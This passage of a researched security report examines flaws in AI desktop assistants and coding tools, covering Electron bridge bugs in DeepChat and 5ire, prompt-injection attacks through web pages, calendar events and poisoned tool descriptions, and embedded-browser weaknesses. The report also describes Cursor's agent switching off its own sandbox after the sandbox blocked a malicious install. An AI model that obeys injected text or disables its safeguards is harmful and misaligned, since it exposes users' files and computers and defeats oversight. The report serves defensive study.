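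Finding such a chain automatically is hard. The usual method is fuzzing, or running a program on many varied inputs to see whether any does something dangerous. With four steps, most inputs fail at the first and never reach the later steps.

In Yu and colleagues' tool, Proton, a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, first reads the program's source code and looks for routes from outside data to a dangerous function. It splits each route into segments, mostly at the points where data passes to another process. Proton then fuzzes each segment separately, starting with the inputs that got through the previous one. Finally, it combines the results into one attack and tries it on the complete program.

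Yu and colleagues collected 589 open-source Electron programs from GitHub, each with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks) and with code for handling outside links. The language model flagged 116 of them. Fuzzing produced apparent attacks on 26, and human experts rejected three of those, leaving 23 previously unknown flaws. Of these, 22 let an attacker run commands and one let an attacker write files anywhere. An ordinary end-to-end fuzzer, given the same starting inputs and up to four hours per program, found only six of the 23.

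Several of the vulnerable programs were AI tools, including the chat clients Cherry Studio (version 1.4.11) and DeepChat (0.3.0), the AI program launcher Pinokio (3.9.0) and the data manager Eidos (0.21.0). Their developers have fixed all four. In DeepChat, data from the link reached the page as HTML, and the resulting script could run commands even though the window had all three safe settings.

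DeepChat was typical. Of the 18 programs that Yu and colleagues list individually, only four needed unsafe settings for the attack to work. Checking `nodeIntegration` and `contextIsolation`, as is usually advised, would have missed most of these flaws. Two of the three rejected attacks reached `shell.openExternal` but failed because the program followed other usual advice and accepted only ordinary web addresses.

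The 23 flaws amount to about 4% of the programs, but this figure can't be generalized to all Electron programs because Yu and colleagues chose programs that accept outside links. Proton may also have missed some flaws. Experts inspected 30 of the 90 programs that Proton flagged but couldn't attack, and found nothing exploitable. They also inspected 30 of the 473 programs that Proton never flagged, but that sample is too small to rule out dozens more flaws in that group.

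None of the attacks used prompt injection, so the study can't show how often a model would repeat an attacker's script. It is still good evidence about what happens once a script is running in the page, because Electron handles the script the same way whether it came from a link or from a model's reply.

### How long Chromium fixes take to arrive

Each Electron program contains its own copy of Chromium, so updating Chrome doesn't update an assistant built on Electron. After Google fixes a flaw in Chromium, Electron's maintainers have to include the fix in a new version of Electron. The program's developers then have to adopt that version and release an update, which the user has to install. The AI code editors Cursor and Windsurf are forks (modified copies) of VS Code, so their developers also have to bring in Microsoft's changes. Meanwhile, attackers can study the published fix to work out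 what the flaw was.

Electron's own part of the delay is short, because its maintainers usually adopt a new Chromium version within one or two weeks, according to endoflife.date. They support the latest three major versions and release a new one every eight weeks, so each version gets fixes for roughly half a year. In mid-November 2026, Electron was still updating versions 45, 44 and 43, which contained Chromium 156, 152 and 150.

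A program on Electron 43 wasn't necessarily missing six versions' worth of security fixes, because the maintainers copy individual fixes into older versions. Electron lists one such fix in the notes for version 40.4.1. The Chromium version number can therefore make a program look more exposed than it is while its Electron version still gets updates. The number is a better guide to exposure once those updates stop.

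The AI editors have sometimes been much slower to update Chromium. In 2025, OX Security's *The Curse of the Fork When Patching Is Not Trivial* reported that Cursor and Windsurf were six major Chromium versions behind, while VS Code was up to date. Their version of Chromium had at least 80 known flaws, and attackers had already used at least four of these against real targets. Both editors were based on VS Code 1.99.3 when the current version was 1.103.2.

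A later report, OX Security's *Forked and Forgotten*, dates the editors' last Chromium update to 21 March 2025 and counts at least 94 known flaws published since then. OX Security contacted both companies on 12 October. Its researchers had used one of the flaws to crash the latest versions of both editors, while a current copy of VS Code was unaffected. Cursor replied that it considered "self-DOS to be out of scope", meaning it didn't count a user crashing their own editor as a security flaw. Windsurf had not replied when the report came out.

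OX Security argues that an attacker could use the same flaw to run code, but it demonstrated only the crash. It also acknowledges that a browser flaw may not apply to a desktop program. Nobody has shown how many of the 94 known flaws in the old browser engine would work against an editor, though seven months is a long time to leave them all unfixed.

The delay has varied since then. Windsurf announced a newer engine in October 2025, while the release notes for Cursor 2.0 gave no Chromium version, as KomodoSec (2025) pointed out. In the Cursor forum thread *What's Cursor's policy on keeping Chromium/Electron versions current?*, a user reported that Cursor 2.4.28 had Chromium 142 when Chrome was at 144. In April 2026, Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026) found Cursor still on Chromium 142 and Claude Desktop on 146, when Chrome had reached 147.

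These gaps will be harder to compare with newer ones. Chrome switched from releasing a new version every four weeks to every two weeks on 8 September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google speeds up Chrome updates with new security-focused release cycle*. A six-version gap used to be about 24 weeks and is now about 12.

Taking over a computer through an old version of Chromium is harder than doing so through a carelessly written bridge function. Hacktron notes that an attacker needs three separate browser flaws if the program is sandboxed and two if the window is not. Both Cursor and Claude Desktop had the sandbox on. But AI is making such attacks cheaper. Hacktron's researcher had Claude Opus write a working attack on the old Chrome version inside the chat program Discord, which had no sandbox on its main window. This took $2,283 in model fees and about 20 hours of the researcher's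 time, and models have improved considerably since April.

Tauri programs avoid much of this delay on Windows, where Microsoft normally updates the shared web view automatically. On macOS and Linux, they depend on updates to the operating system or its packages, so a user who postpones those updates may unknowingly be running an old browser engine.

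## Host functions offered to the page and to the model

An attacker who can run a script in the chat window doesn't need a flaw in Chromium if the shell gives the page a function that starts programs. Yu and colleagues' attack on DeepChat succeeded with all three safe settings on. The shell also gives the model functions, called tools, which an attacker can misuse without running a script in the page.

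### How a message crosses the bridge

Each message that crosses the IPC bridge has a name and often some arguments. For example, the page might save a conversation by sending a message named "save conversation", with the text as its argument. The main process passes the arguments to the handler for that name, which is the code that carries out the request, and sends the result back to the page.

The harm an injected script can do through the bridge depends on which handlers it can reach and how much each one lets the caller control. A save handler that sets the folder and file name itself is fairly safe. If the page supplies the path instead, the script can overwrite any file the user can change, including files the computer runs at the next login.

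Context isolation doesn't stop a script in the page from calling a bridge function, because developers built the bridge for the page to call. If the function's handler starts whatever program the page names, the renderer sandbox doesn't stop that either, because the main process starts the program outside the sandbox.

Developers can also expose too much by giving the page the general function for sending messages. A carefully written preload script has a small function for each job, which sends one fixed message. The general function takes the message name as an argument. Exposing it saves developers from writing a new bridge function for every feature, but it also lets the page reach every handler in the main process, including those the developers wrote for a settings screen and never expected a chat message to reach.

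### DeepChat's diagrams

DeepChat is an open-source desktop program that connects models to tools and MCP servers. It displays diagrams that the model writes in a notation called Mermaid. GCVE's *CVE-2025-67744* (2025) attributes a critical flaw in DeepChat to a combination of two problems. Unsafe Mermaid settings let a diagram run a script in the page, and the page had access to Electron's interface for sending messages to the main process. A script in a diagram could therefore run commands on the computer. Version 0.5.3 fixes the flaw.

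Stefani (2025) points out in *DeepChat AI agent XSS-to-RCE via Mermaid and Electron IPC* that the attacker would not have needed to break out of a sandbox. The commands ran with DeepChat's permissions, so the attacker could have accessed stored conversations, API keys (passwords that programs use for online services), local files and any connected tools. The attacker could also have added new MCP connections, which might have outlasted the original conversation.

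NVD scores the flaw 9.6, while GitHub, which issued the record, gives 9.7 for the same inputs. On the day GitHub published the record, CISA noted a proof of concept but no real attacks. To use the flaw through prompt injection, an attacker would have to get the model to write the harmful diagram. Stefani lists documents, outside tools and model output among the possible sources of such content. A request for a diagram looks more innocent than a request to run a command, but Stefani doesn't report testing how often a model would comply.

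Fixing either problem would have stopped this attack. Fixing the bridge would have been more valuable, because a narrow bridge also limits what scripts can do if they get in some other way. DeepChat's history shows why that protection is needed.

### Incomplete fixes in DeepChat

CVE-2025-67744 was the fourth flaw published in just over three months that let a DeepChat diagram reach the exposed bridge. OSV's *CVE-2025-58768* (2025) describes the first, from September 2025, in which the program inserted diagram content directly into the page as HTML. OSV attributes this mainly to the developers' incomplete fix for an earlier XSS flaw. They repaired the diagram component in version 0.3.5, but diagram scripts could still reach the bridge afterwards.

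On 3 December, GitHub published another diagram flaw, which affected versions up to 0.5.0. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-66222* (2025), a script could use the bridge to register a malicious MCP server and start it. A patch followed, but five days later NVD's *CVE-2025-66481* called it insufficient. The patch removed dangerous HTML attributes from the diagram's text, but an attacker could write them in a form that the patch missed and the browser still parsed. Version 0.5.1 was therefore still vulnerable, and the fix came later, in 0.5.3. GCVE doesn't specify whether 0.5.3 narrowed the bridge or only made the diagrams safer.

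The same kind of filter failed again in May 2026, this time for SVG images. OSV's *CVE-2026-43900* (2026) explains that DeepChat's sanitiser searched an image's text for script addresses before the browser decoded it. An encoded address could therefore pass the search, and the script could run when the user interacted with the image. OSV scores the flaw 9.3 but mentions only a script in the page, not commands on the computer. Perhaps the bridge was more limited by then, but the record doesn't give enough detail to tell.

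OSV's *CVE-2025-55733* describes a flaw from August 2025 that let a link on any website open DeepChat and run code on the visitor's computer. Version 0.3.1 fixed it. Yu and colleagues attacked version 0.3.0 through this type of link, so they probably used the same flaw.

As part of the repair, the preload script checked whether a link's web address was safe before passing it to `shell.openExternal`, the function that hands addresses to the operating system. But a link can also request a new window, and DeepChat's main process handled those requests separately. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-43899* (2026), it passed the address to the same function without the check. An ordinary Markdown link in a model's reply could therefore bypass the repair. This flaw scored 9.6, and the developers fixed it in version 1.0.4-beta.1, about nine months after the original flaw became public.

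### 5ire and the function that creates servers

5ire is another open-source desktop assistant that can connect to MCP servers. In May 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-47777* (2025) reported that 5ire didn't sanitise chatbot replies well enough. A script in a reply stayed in the saved conversation and could run code on the computer, because the page had access to privileged Electron functions and 5ire handled some types of address unsafely. The flaw has a severity score of 9.6, and version 0.11.1 fixes it.

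Eight months later, the program had a similar flaw, CVE-2026-22792. CVE Program's *5ire vulnerable to Remote Code Execution (RCE)* (2026) reports that the page again displayed untrusted HTML, which allowed a script to run and call a bridge function that created MCP servers. Version 0.15.3 fixes the flaw.

Creating a local MCP server means running a program on the user's computer. The user normally gives the assistant a command that starts the server. The assistant saves and runs the command, then requests a list of the server's tools. If an attacker supplies the command, the attack succeeds as soon as the program starts, even if the program isn't a working MCP server.

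A function that creates local servers can therefore run any command, but its name doesn't show this, so a developer searching the bridge for functions that run commands could easily overlook it. Developers have a legitimate reason to offer it, because users need some way to add servers, and in many assistants the settings screen is part of the same page as the chat. Attackers can achieve the same result by having an agent edit the file that lists the servers.

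5ire had at least three other flaws of this kind. GCVE's *CVE-2025-58357* (2025) describes one that involved "script gadgets", pieces of a page's own code that can turn harmless-looking HTML into a running script. It lists web pages with injected prompts, compromised MCP servers and misused tools as ways for an attacker to deliver the text, so it is one of the few records for either program that explicitly connect prompt injection to host compromise. The flaw's EPSS score, which estimates the chance of an attack in the next 30 days, was under 0.1% in April 2026.

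Another flaw was in 5ire's Mermaid diagram plug-in, which ran on a loose security setting that allowed HTML inside a diagram, according to CVE Program's *5ire vulnerable to Remote Code Execution (RCE) via mermaid* (2025). The record lists the flaw as unpatched and version 0.15.2 as affected, but it also links to a code change and to the 0.15.2 release, so the fixed version is unclear. It is safer to assume that 0.15.2 is vulnerable. The last flaw was in charts. NVD's *CVE-2026-22793* (2026) reports that the page ran code contained in a chart's options, and that this code could then reach privileged functions.

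| Program | Published | Flaw | Where the attacker's text took effect | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5ire | May 2025 | CVE-2025-47777 | Chatbot replies | Before 0.11.1 |
| DeepChat | August 2025 | CVE-2025-55733 | Links from websites | Before 0.3.1 |
| 5ire | September 2025 | CVE-2025-58357 | Chat page's own code | 0.13.2, fixed in 0.14.0 |
| DeepChat | September 2025 | CVE-2025-58768 | Diagrams | Before 0.3.5 |
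| DeepChat | December 2025 | CVE-2025-66222 | Diagrams | 0.5.0 and earlier |
| DeepChat | December 2025 | CVE-2025-66481 | Diagrams | 0.5.1 and earlier |
| DeepChat | December 2025 | CVE-2025-67744 | Diagrams | Before 0.5.3 |
| 5ire | December 2025 | CVE-2025-68669 | Diagrams | 0.15.2 and earlier |
| 5ire | January 2026 | CVE-2026-22792 | HTML in the chat | Before 0.15.3 |
| 5ire | January 2026 | CVE-2026-22793 | Charts | Before 0.15.3 |
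| DeepChat | May 2026 | CVE-2026-43899 | Links in replies | Before 1.0.4-beta.1 |
| DeepChat | May 2026 | CVE-2026-43900 | SVG images | Before 1.0.4-beta.1 |

Three of DeepChat's records list an incomplete earlier fix as the cause, but none of 5ire's do. 5ire's flaws were mostly in separate components, so its developers may have fixed each one properly and still left the others open.

In both programs, though, scripts from several components could reach the same privileged functions. If the developers had restricted what scripts could do through the bridge after the first flaw, most of the later flaws would probably have been ordinary XSS, letting a script read the conversation but not start a program. Developers are tempted to repair only the component where the script got in, because that small change visibly stops the reported attack, while restricting the bridge means rewriting every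 feature that depends on it.

Twelve flaws in a year don't show that DeepChat and 5ire are less secure than other assistants. Both are open source, so anyone can study their code, and both publish advisories. The first flaw found in a program also tends to attract other researchers. A commercial program with the same mistakes could have far fewer published flaws.

### Tools as functions offered to the model

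Much like a message on the bridge, a tool call has a name and arguments, and code with access to the computer acts on it. But a tool call comes from the model's output, so sanitising the chat window does not affect it.

Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat program, lets users add tools by installing extensions from a marketplace with one click. Each extension is a local MCP server packaged with a list of its functions. These extensions ran without a sandbox and could read any of the user's files or run any command. Koi Security compares them with Chrome extensions, which look similar but run inside the browser's sandbox.

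*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026), however, lists sandboxing among Claude Desktop's protections. Koi Security's evidence is more direct. Its researchers got three extensions to run system commands that created a file on the computer, so any limits in place did not prevent host compromise.

### Koi Security and three official extensions

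The three extensions, which Anthropic wrote and published, connected Claude to Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes on a Mac. Together they had more than 350,000 downloads. They inserted text from the tool call into short programs they built in AppleScript, a language for controlling Mac applications.

The extensions didn't escape that text first. For example, when Claude used the Chrome extension to open a web address, the extension put the address between quotation marks in an AppleScript command. A quotation mark in the address could end the quoted text early, as with AnythingLLM's image descriptions, but here the Mac would run the rest directly as code.

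Koi Security describes how an attacker could have used this flaw. The user asks Claude where to play a sport in Brooklyn, and Claude searches the web. One result leads to the attacker's server, which detects that the request comes from Claude and returns a page with hidden instructions to open a map at a certain address. Claude passes that address to the Chrome extension, and the attacker's code then runs on the user's Mac.

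In this attack, the model receives an ordinary request. Opening a map is a sensible way to answer the question, so a model trained to refuse dangerous actions is unlikely to refuse this one. The danger is in a few characters of the address, which take effect only through the extension's code.

Koi Security showed that the extensions would run injected commands, but it gave no figures for how often Claude would follow malicious instructions on a web page, so the chance of a successful attack through a web search is not well established.

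Koi Security reported the flaws on 3 July 2025. Anthropic accepted the findings and rated the flaws as high severity (CVSS 8.9). It began partial fixes between mid-July and mid-August and released full ones on 28 August in version 0.1.9 of the extensions, which escapes the text properly. Koi Security confirmed the fixes on 19 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection* gives 5 November as the date Koi Security published its report.

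### LayerX and the calendar event

In February 2026, the browser security company LayerX published a different attack on Claude Desktop that needed no coding mistake in any extension. The user had connected Claude to Google Calendar and installed Desktop Commander, an extension that can run code on the computer. According to LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, a vague request to deal with recent calendar events was enough to trigger the attack. Claude read an event containing instructions to download and run code, and used Desktop Commander to follow them.

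The calendar tool returned an event and Desktop Commander ran what it received, as their developers intended. LayerX argues that the fault lies in the connection between the tools, because Claude could pass text from a low-risk source to a high-risk tool without asking the user.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic declined to fix this, telling LayerX that the problem "falls outside our current threat model". Anthropic reasoned that users choose which MCP servers to run and what to permit them. A spokesperson added that the attack works only if the user has deliberately installed the tools and allowed them to run without permission prompts, and advised users to treat MCP servers like any other third-party software.

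That condition makes the attack much less alarming than LayerX's headline suggests. LayerX emphasises that no confirmation prompt appeared, but by Anthropic's account the user had already turned prompts off for these tools. LayerX also calls the attack "zero-click" and gives it the maximum CVSS score of 10. Under version 3 of CVSS, a flaw can't score 10 if the attack needs any action by the user, and in AnythingLLM's record, asking the assistant a question counts as such an action. By that standard, this attack would score at most 9.6. LayerX says the problem affects 50 extensions and more than 10,000 users, but it demonstrates only one combination of tools.

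Anthropic's answer leaves part of the problem unsolved. A user who lets Desktop Commander run without asking for permission has decided to trust that extension, and perhaps to trust Claude with it, but probably not to trust everyone who can send a calendar invitation. The permission covers every call to the tool, whatever text led to it, so the user can't allow their own requests while refusing a stranger's.

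The two responses also suggest which kinds of problems a vendor will fix. Koi Security identified a faulty line of code in Anthropic's own extensions, and a small change fixed it. LayerX objected to the assistant combining tools freely, which it is designed to do. Changing that would make the assistant less useful to all its users.

Huang and colleagues rate Claude Desktop's risk as low to medium, partly because most dangerous steps need the user's explicit confirmation. This matches Anthropic's account, but the rating applies only while those confirmations are on.

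### Extensions from a hostile developer

The extensions in both reports came from developers who meant no harm. A hostile developer who persuades someone to install a local MCP server doesn't need prompt injection, because the server is already a program running with the user's rights. A remote server can also cause harm on the user's computer by getting the model to use other tools.

Huang and colleagues study tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. The model may follow a hidden instruction to first read a private file with a different tool. In a variant called a "rug pull", the tool is harmless when the user approves it but changes afterwards. A check at installation can't catch this, so a shell would need to detect changes to the description and ask for approval again.

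### Designing functions that an attacker can't misuse

Developers can apply much the same rules to a bridge and to a set of tools. Stefani recommends treating everything in the page as untrusted, whether it came from a user or a model, and giving the page only functions for specific tasks. The page should not have access to the raw messaging interface. A well-designed function leaves few choices to the caller, so "save this conversation" is much safer than "write this text to this path". Developers have to judge a function by what it can cause, since one with a harmless name, such as "create a server", may be very powerful.

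Electron advises developers to check the sender of each message. This works best if the settings have their own window, which never displays model output, because the handler that adds MCP servers can then refuse any message from the chat window. If the settings and the chat share a page, the check achieves little, because an injected script's messages have the same sender as messages from the developers' own code.

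For tools, the nearest equivalent is to track what the model has read. After fetching a calendar event, for example, a shell could require the user's approval before the next call to a tool that runs code. But the shell can't determine whether the event caused the call, so a cautious rule would interrupt many legitimate tasks, and users might turn it off.

Applications should check arguments as close as possible to the dangerous operation. DeepChat checked addresses in the preload script, so the code for new windows could bypass the check. A single function around `shell.openExternal`, which all other code had to use, would have checked addresses from both routes. Accepting only what is known to be good, such as an ordinary web address, is also safer than searching for everything bad. DeepChat's filters for diagrams and images both failed because an attacker could write the blocked content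 in another way.

When a function has to pass text to a command interpreter, it should keep the text separate from the command, as parameterised queries do for databases. Escaping, which Anthropic used to fix its extensions, also works, but developers have to remember to do it every time they insert text into a command.

The page should have no general function for running programs, and a function that adds a local server should count as one. The main process can instead show the user the full command in its own dialog box and wait for approval. A dialog box drawn by the page wouldn't be enough, because an injected script could press the approval button.

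Stefani acknowledges that these rules restrict what users can do, while developers of AI programs are mostly trying to let users do more. A chat program usually doesn't need a general "run" function, but a coding agent does, since it has to run tests and build programs that nobody could list in advance. Its developers can't make the terminal tool narrow, so they have to limit what the commands can reach or have the agent ask the user before running them.

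## Browsers built into assistants and editors

A chat window only has to display a model's replies, so its developers can remove every script from them. Many coding assistants now also contain a browser, and most modern websites don't work without scripts. The developers therefore have to let untrusted code from websites run inside the program that holds the agent, its terminal and the user's project.

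Agents use these browsers to preview web applications they have built, read documentation and click through an interface (Cornelißen, 2026, *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*). Suppose a user asks an agent to add a search box to a website. The agent edits the files, opens the site in the built-in browser, types a word into the box and checks the results. If the agent had no browser, the user would have to test the search box and describe each problem to the agent.

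### What an ordinary browser guarantees

An ordinary browser treats every page as possibly hostile. Zorz (2026), in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code*, gives three rules that follow from this:

- A page can't run commands on the user's computer.
- A local file opened as a page can't read the user's other files. Someone who opens a downloaded report doesn't expose the rest of their documents.
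- Only the browser writes the address bar. A page can copy a bank's login form perfectly, but it can't put the bank's address above the form, so the address is often the user's only way to spot a fake.

Browsers also enforce the same-origin policy between websites. According to the University of Washington, the policy dates to 1995 and applies even when one site embeds another.

These limits interfere with an assistant's work. An agent has to read what a tab shows, and a local project may contain files that need to load one another. According to Zorz, the vendors of five popular products loosened the limits in their built-in browsers for such reasons.

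### The EMBRACE research

On 29 October 2026, Forever Security published research by Gal Weizman on the browsers in Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. In each product, one of the three rules failed. Forever named the pattern EMBRACE, which Spcnet.it's *EMBRACE* (2026) expands as "EMbedded BRowser, trusted like a real one". The table combines the accounts by Zorz, Cornelißen and Spcnet.it, and all its dates are in 2026.

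| Product | Rule that failed | Reported | Vendor's response | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Pages can't run commands | 10 September | No reply to Forever | 1 October, no version number given |
| GitHub Copilot | Only the browser writes the address bar | Forever found it on 26 September | GitHub fixed it before Forever reported it | Version 1.1.29, 13 October |
| Claude Desktop | Local files can't read other files | 23 July | Anthropic declined Forever's report, then accepted one that Noma Security filed on 24 July | Not announced |
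| Codex | Local files can't read other files | 27 July | No reply to Forever; OpenAI told The Register that it was working on a solution | None as of 30 October |
| VS Code | Local files can't read other files | 10 September | Microsoft declined the report | None as of 30 October |

Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports, saying the user had agreed to trust the project folder. Weizman thinks this agreement provides no protection.

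Cornelißen checked the release notes of VS Code 1.144.0, from 28 October, and Codex 0.166.0, from 29 October, and found no matching fix in either. Both programs get frequent updates, so Microsoft or OpenAI may have released a fix since. Claude Desktop's status is less clear, because neither Anthropic nor Forever has said whether a fix exists. Until the vendors announce fixes, it is safer to assume that all three programs are still vulnerable.

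Forever sells monitoring for AI agents on users' computers, so its report is also an advertisement, as Cornelißen points out. But the vendors' actions support its main findings. Cursor and GitHub changed their products, Anthropic accepted a report of the same problem from a different company, and OpenAI acknowledged the flaw in Codex. Microsoft objected to calling the behaviour a flaw but did not dispute that it occurs.

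Forever's estimate of how many people are affected deserves more doubt. *AI 코딩 도구 5종 내장 브라우저 모두 뚫렸다* (송, 2026) reports that the company put the number at hundreds of millions, citing about 40 million VS Code developers and more than 5 million weekly Codex users. Those figures total about 45 million. They also count everyone who has the software, while an attack requires someone to open a hostile page or project.

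### Cursor's browser and the agent

Of the five flaws, only the one in Cursor needed the model to follow an attacker's instructions. Cursor's built-in browser gave every web page something like an IPC bridge, a function that, according to Cornelißen, could put content into the box where the user writes to the agent.

Forever's test page displayed a harmless-looking setup button with instructions for the agent hidden behind it. The agent turned these into a command to install a software package and asked the user for permission, which took one press of the Enter key to give. Cursor's sandbox blocked the installation. The agent then turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. This time the package's installation script ran and opened the calculator, so the attack had compromised the host.

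The attack didn't work every time, because it depended on how the model behaved. It would have failed at the start if the model had ignored the hidden text, or near the end if the model had stopped when the sandbox blocked it. 송 reports that Weizman, when asked whether people should expect agents to work around safeguards, answered "of course" and mentioned seeing the same behaviour in other research.

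The model was able to switch the sandbox off because Cursor's developers had given it that option. Agents often retry failed commands, and the model probably handles a sandbox that blocks an installation like any other obstacle. A sandbox can't contain a misled agent if the agent can turn it off. The shell also gave the page a direct route into the agent's input, which would have been a mistake even with a much more careful model.

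Cursor published no advisory for this flaw, so developers may not find it in a public database. It's also hard to tell whether Cursor blocked the page's access to the agent, changed the sandbox, or both.

### Files that one click could expose

In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a single local page opened in the built-in browser could read files anywhere on the disk and send them to an attacker. Codex did not confine the page to its project folder. VS Code and Claude Desktop are supposed to, but Forever found that this limit could fail.

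On Forever's test machine, the attack collected access tokens, settings files that often contain passwords, and SSH keys, which developers use to log in to other computers. The attack doesn't let the attacker run programs on the victim's computer, but the stolen keys may let them run programs on the company's servers, which could matter more than control of one laptop.

The user has to click a link to a page in the attacker's project. In Forever's scenario, the assistant offers that link while helping to set up the project, so the user has some reason to trust it. But the model only passes the link along. The page carries out the attack, so a user who found it without the assistant and opened it in the built-in browser would lose the same files. Making the model resist every prompt injection would therefore not fix the flaw, though the model might warn the user about the project.

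Cornelißen advises developers not to open local pages written by strangers in these browsers until the flaws are fixed. An ordinary browser restricts the same page much more tightly. Keeping passwords and tokens in a password manager rather than plain files leaves less for an attacker to find.

### A false address in GitHub Copilot

In version 1.1.27 of GitHub Copilot, a page in the preview could supply the address that the program displayed. Copilot checked only that the text looked like a web address, not that it matched the page's real one. An attacker could exploit this without misleading the model or having access to files. Forever's page showed a fake login form under GitHub's own login address.

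The user still had to type in a password, so this could be used for phishing but not to run code. But Copilot also gave the false address to the agent. An agent that checked the address before filling in a form would have been misled too, and it might have told a user who asked that the page was genuine.

Avoiding this flaw would also have removed less functionality than avoiding any of the other four. Letting a page read local files makes some previews work, and letting it reach the agent may save the user some copying. But the program already has the address it loaded, so it gains very little by getting the address from the page.

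### Changing Cursor's browser from outside

The built-in browser is a set of files on the user's disk, and other software may be able to change them. The security company Knostic demonstrated this with a malicious MCP server in *MCP Hijacking of Cursor's New Browser* (Munis). When the user enabled the server, it altered Cursor's own code. After a restart, Cursor's browser showed a fake login page that sent the user's password to a remote server.

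VS Code checks some of its files for unexpected changes, but Munis found that Cursor didn't do this for the features its developers had added to VS Code, including the browser. The attack also worked as a VS Code extension. Munis notified Cursor before publication but doesn't mention a fix.

The missing checks would have helped less than Knostic suggests, because a malicious local MCP server has already compromised the host by the time it can change the browser. The server could also try to tamper with the checks, and Knostic had overridden VS Code's checks in earlier work. Knostic presents the missing checks as a serious weakness, and it sells a product that protects against malicious servers and extensions.

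The browser gives the attacker a convincing place to ask for a password, because a user who would distrust a strange new window may trust a login page inside their own editor. The altered code may also remain after the user removes the server, since the attack doesn't require the server to keep running. Munis recommends reviewing the source code of every server and extension before installing it, which is sound advice, but most users can't do this.

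### Keyboard shortcuts in VS Code's web views

VS Code has long had a good design for safe previews. It displays Markdown previews and Jupyter notebooks (documents that combine text, code and the code's output) in frames called web views, each with a different origin from the main window. The same-origin policy therefore keeps a script in a notebook from using Node.js or calling the editor's functions.

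In June 2026, the security researcher Ammar Askar published a way around this separation in *1-Click GitHub Token Stealing via a VSCode Bug*. He traces it to the way VS Code handles keyboard shortcuts. When a user clicks inside a web view and presses a key, the browser delivers the key press only to that frame, so shortcuts for the rest of the editor would stop working. VS Code's developers solved this by having each web view forward key presses to the main window as messages.

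A script in the web view could send the same messages, and the main window treated them as the user's own key presses. The script couldn't type text this way, but it could trigger keyboard shortcuts. Askar found a combination of shortcuts that made the editor install an extension the attacker chose.

The flaw was most dangerous on github.dev, a website that runs VS Code in a browser tab. Clicking a link was enough to start the attack there, though some visitors first saw a sign-in dialog. The installed extension could then steal a token that gave access to all the user's GitHub repositories, including private ones.

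The desktop version had the same flaw. An attacker had to persuade the user to copy a project and open a notebook in it, which is harder than getting someone to click a link. But extensions in desktop VS Code can start programs, so the attacker could have taken control of the user's computer instead of stealing a token. The attack needed no language model in either version.

Microsoft responded within a day. On 3 June it made the web version ask for confirmation before opening notebooks, and it stopped commands from skipping the check on an extension's publisher. It also merged a change that keeps notebook web views from forwarding key presses. OODA Loop's *VS Code Vulnerability Allows One-Click GitHub Token Theft* described the desktop version as still unpatched at that point. This fits Askar's timeline, because desktop users get a merged change only when Microsoft releases a new version.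 A copy of VS Code updated since the summer should include the change.

Askar had given a contact at GitHub only an hour's notice, so the details were public before any fix existed. He says he did this because of how Microsoft had handled earlier reports. In 2023, he reported a flaw that let code from an untrusted project run, and Microsoft took almost two months to fix it, rated it as moderate and paid no reward. Publishing so early left users of the web version at risk for about a day and desktop users for longer, though Microsoft also wrote a fix far faster than in 2023.

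VS Code also sanitises the Markdown on an extension's information page and blocks all scripts there with a content security policy. Without those precautions, Askar notes, an attacker might have used the flaw to compromise a desktop user by sending them a link to an extension.

### Old web flaws in new browsers

In January 2026, the security company Trail of Bits argued in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* that AI browsers bring back problems web developers had spent years learning to prevent. The company described attacks on several browsers in which an agent acts for the user. It blamed inadequate isolation, meaning data moves too freely between the agent's conversation, the websites the user visits, the model's servers and the rest of the internet.

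Trail of Bits divides these unwanted movements of data into four types. Untrusted text can enter the conversation, and so can private data from a website. Data from the conversation can change something on a website, such as which account the user is logged in to, or be sent to an outside server in a request. An attacker who can only add text to the conversation can make the agent give false answers. If the agent can also fetch private data and send requests, the attacker can steal that data.

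In one test, a planted document made the agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. The attack resembled cross-site scripting (XSS), in which a browser runs an attacker's text as code, except that here the model followed the text as instructions. Both attacks make a trusted program display what the attacker wants.

Another attack resembled cross-site request forgery (CSRF), an old attack in which a hostile page makes the browser send a request to another site where the user is logged in. The browser attaches the user's cookies, small pieces of data that keep them logged in, so the site accepts the request as the user's. Trail of Bits planted instructions for the agent to open a site where the user was logged in, find a name there and put it in a web address that the attacker could observe. The agent's requests also carried the user's cookies, so the site returned the private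 page.

Trail of Bits also sent a malicious direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary of their messages, the agent followed the planted instructions and leaked contact names or parts of other messages. This attack is close to stored XSS, where an attacker leaves a script on a site for other users' browsers to run. It would also apply to other sites that show text from strangers, including most social media.

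Trail of Bits doesn't name the products because their vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so outsiders can't check whether the vendors have fixed the flaws. The attacks stole or changed data but didn't run code on the computer. Trail of Bits warns that many AI browsers use Chromium versions that are weeks or months out of date, so an attacker could combine prompt injection with a known browser flaw, but it doesn't report doing so.

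Claude Dispatch let users send tasks from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop. In November 2026, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* reported that a browser extension able to control the Claude website could use Dispatch to run code through Claude Desktop, even on a different computer. As with CSRF, the program treated a request from the user's session as proof that the user had made it. The victim must already have installed a malicious extension, which is a serious compromise in itself. Anthropic accepted the report and planned to retire Dispatch around the end of October, but Weizman says other Claude features share the design.

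Escaping prevents much cross-site scripting (XSS), an older web flaw, but no similar defense exists for text that a model reads. Web developers' experience is therefore more useful for limiting what a misled agent can access than for keeping it from being misled.

### What isolation would cost

Trail of Bits' simplest proposal is to run the agent's browser separately from the user's, with no access to their cookies, history or saved data. This would have stopped the attack that resembled CSRF, because the agent would have reached the other site as an anonymous visitor. But then the agent couldn't read the user's email or book a trip through their account, and tasks like these are much of the reason people want an AI browser. The user could log in again for each task, but this would interrupt them more often.

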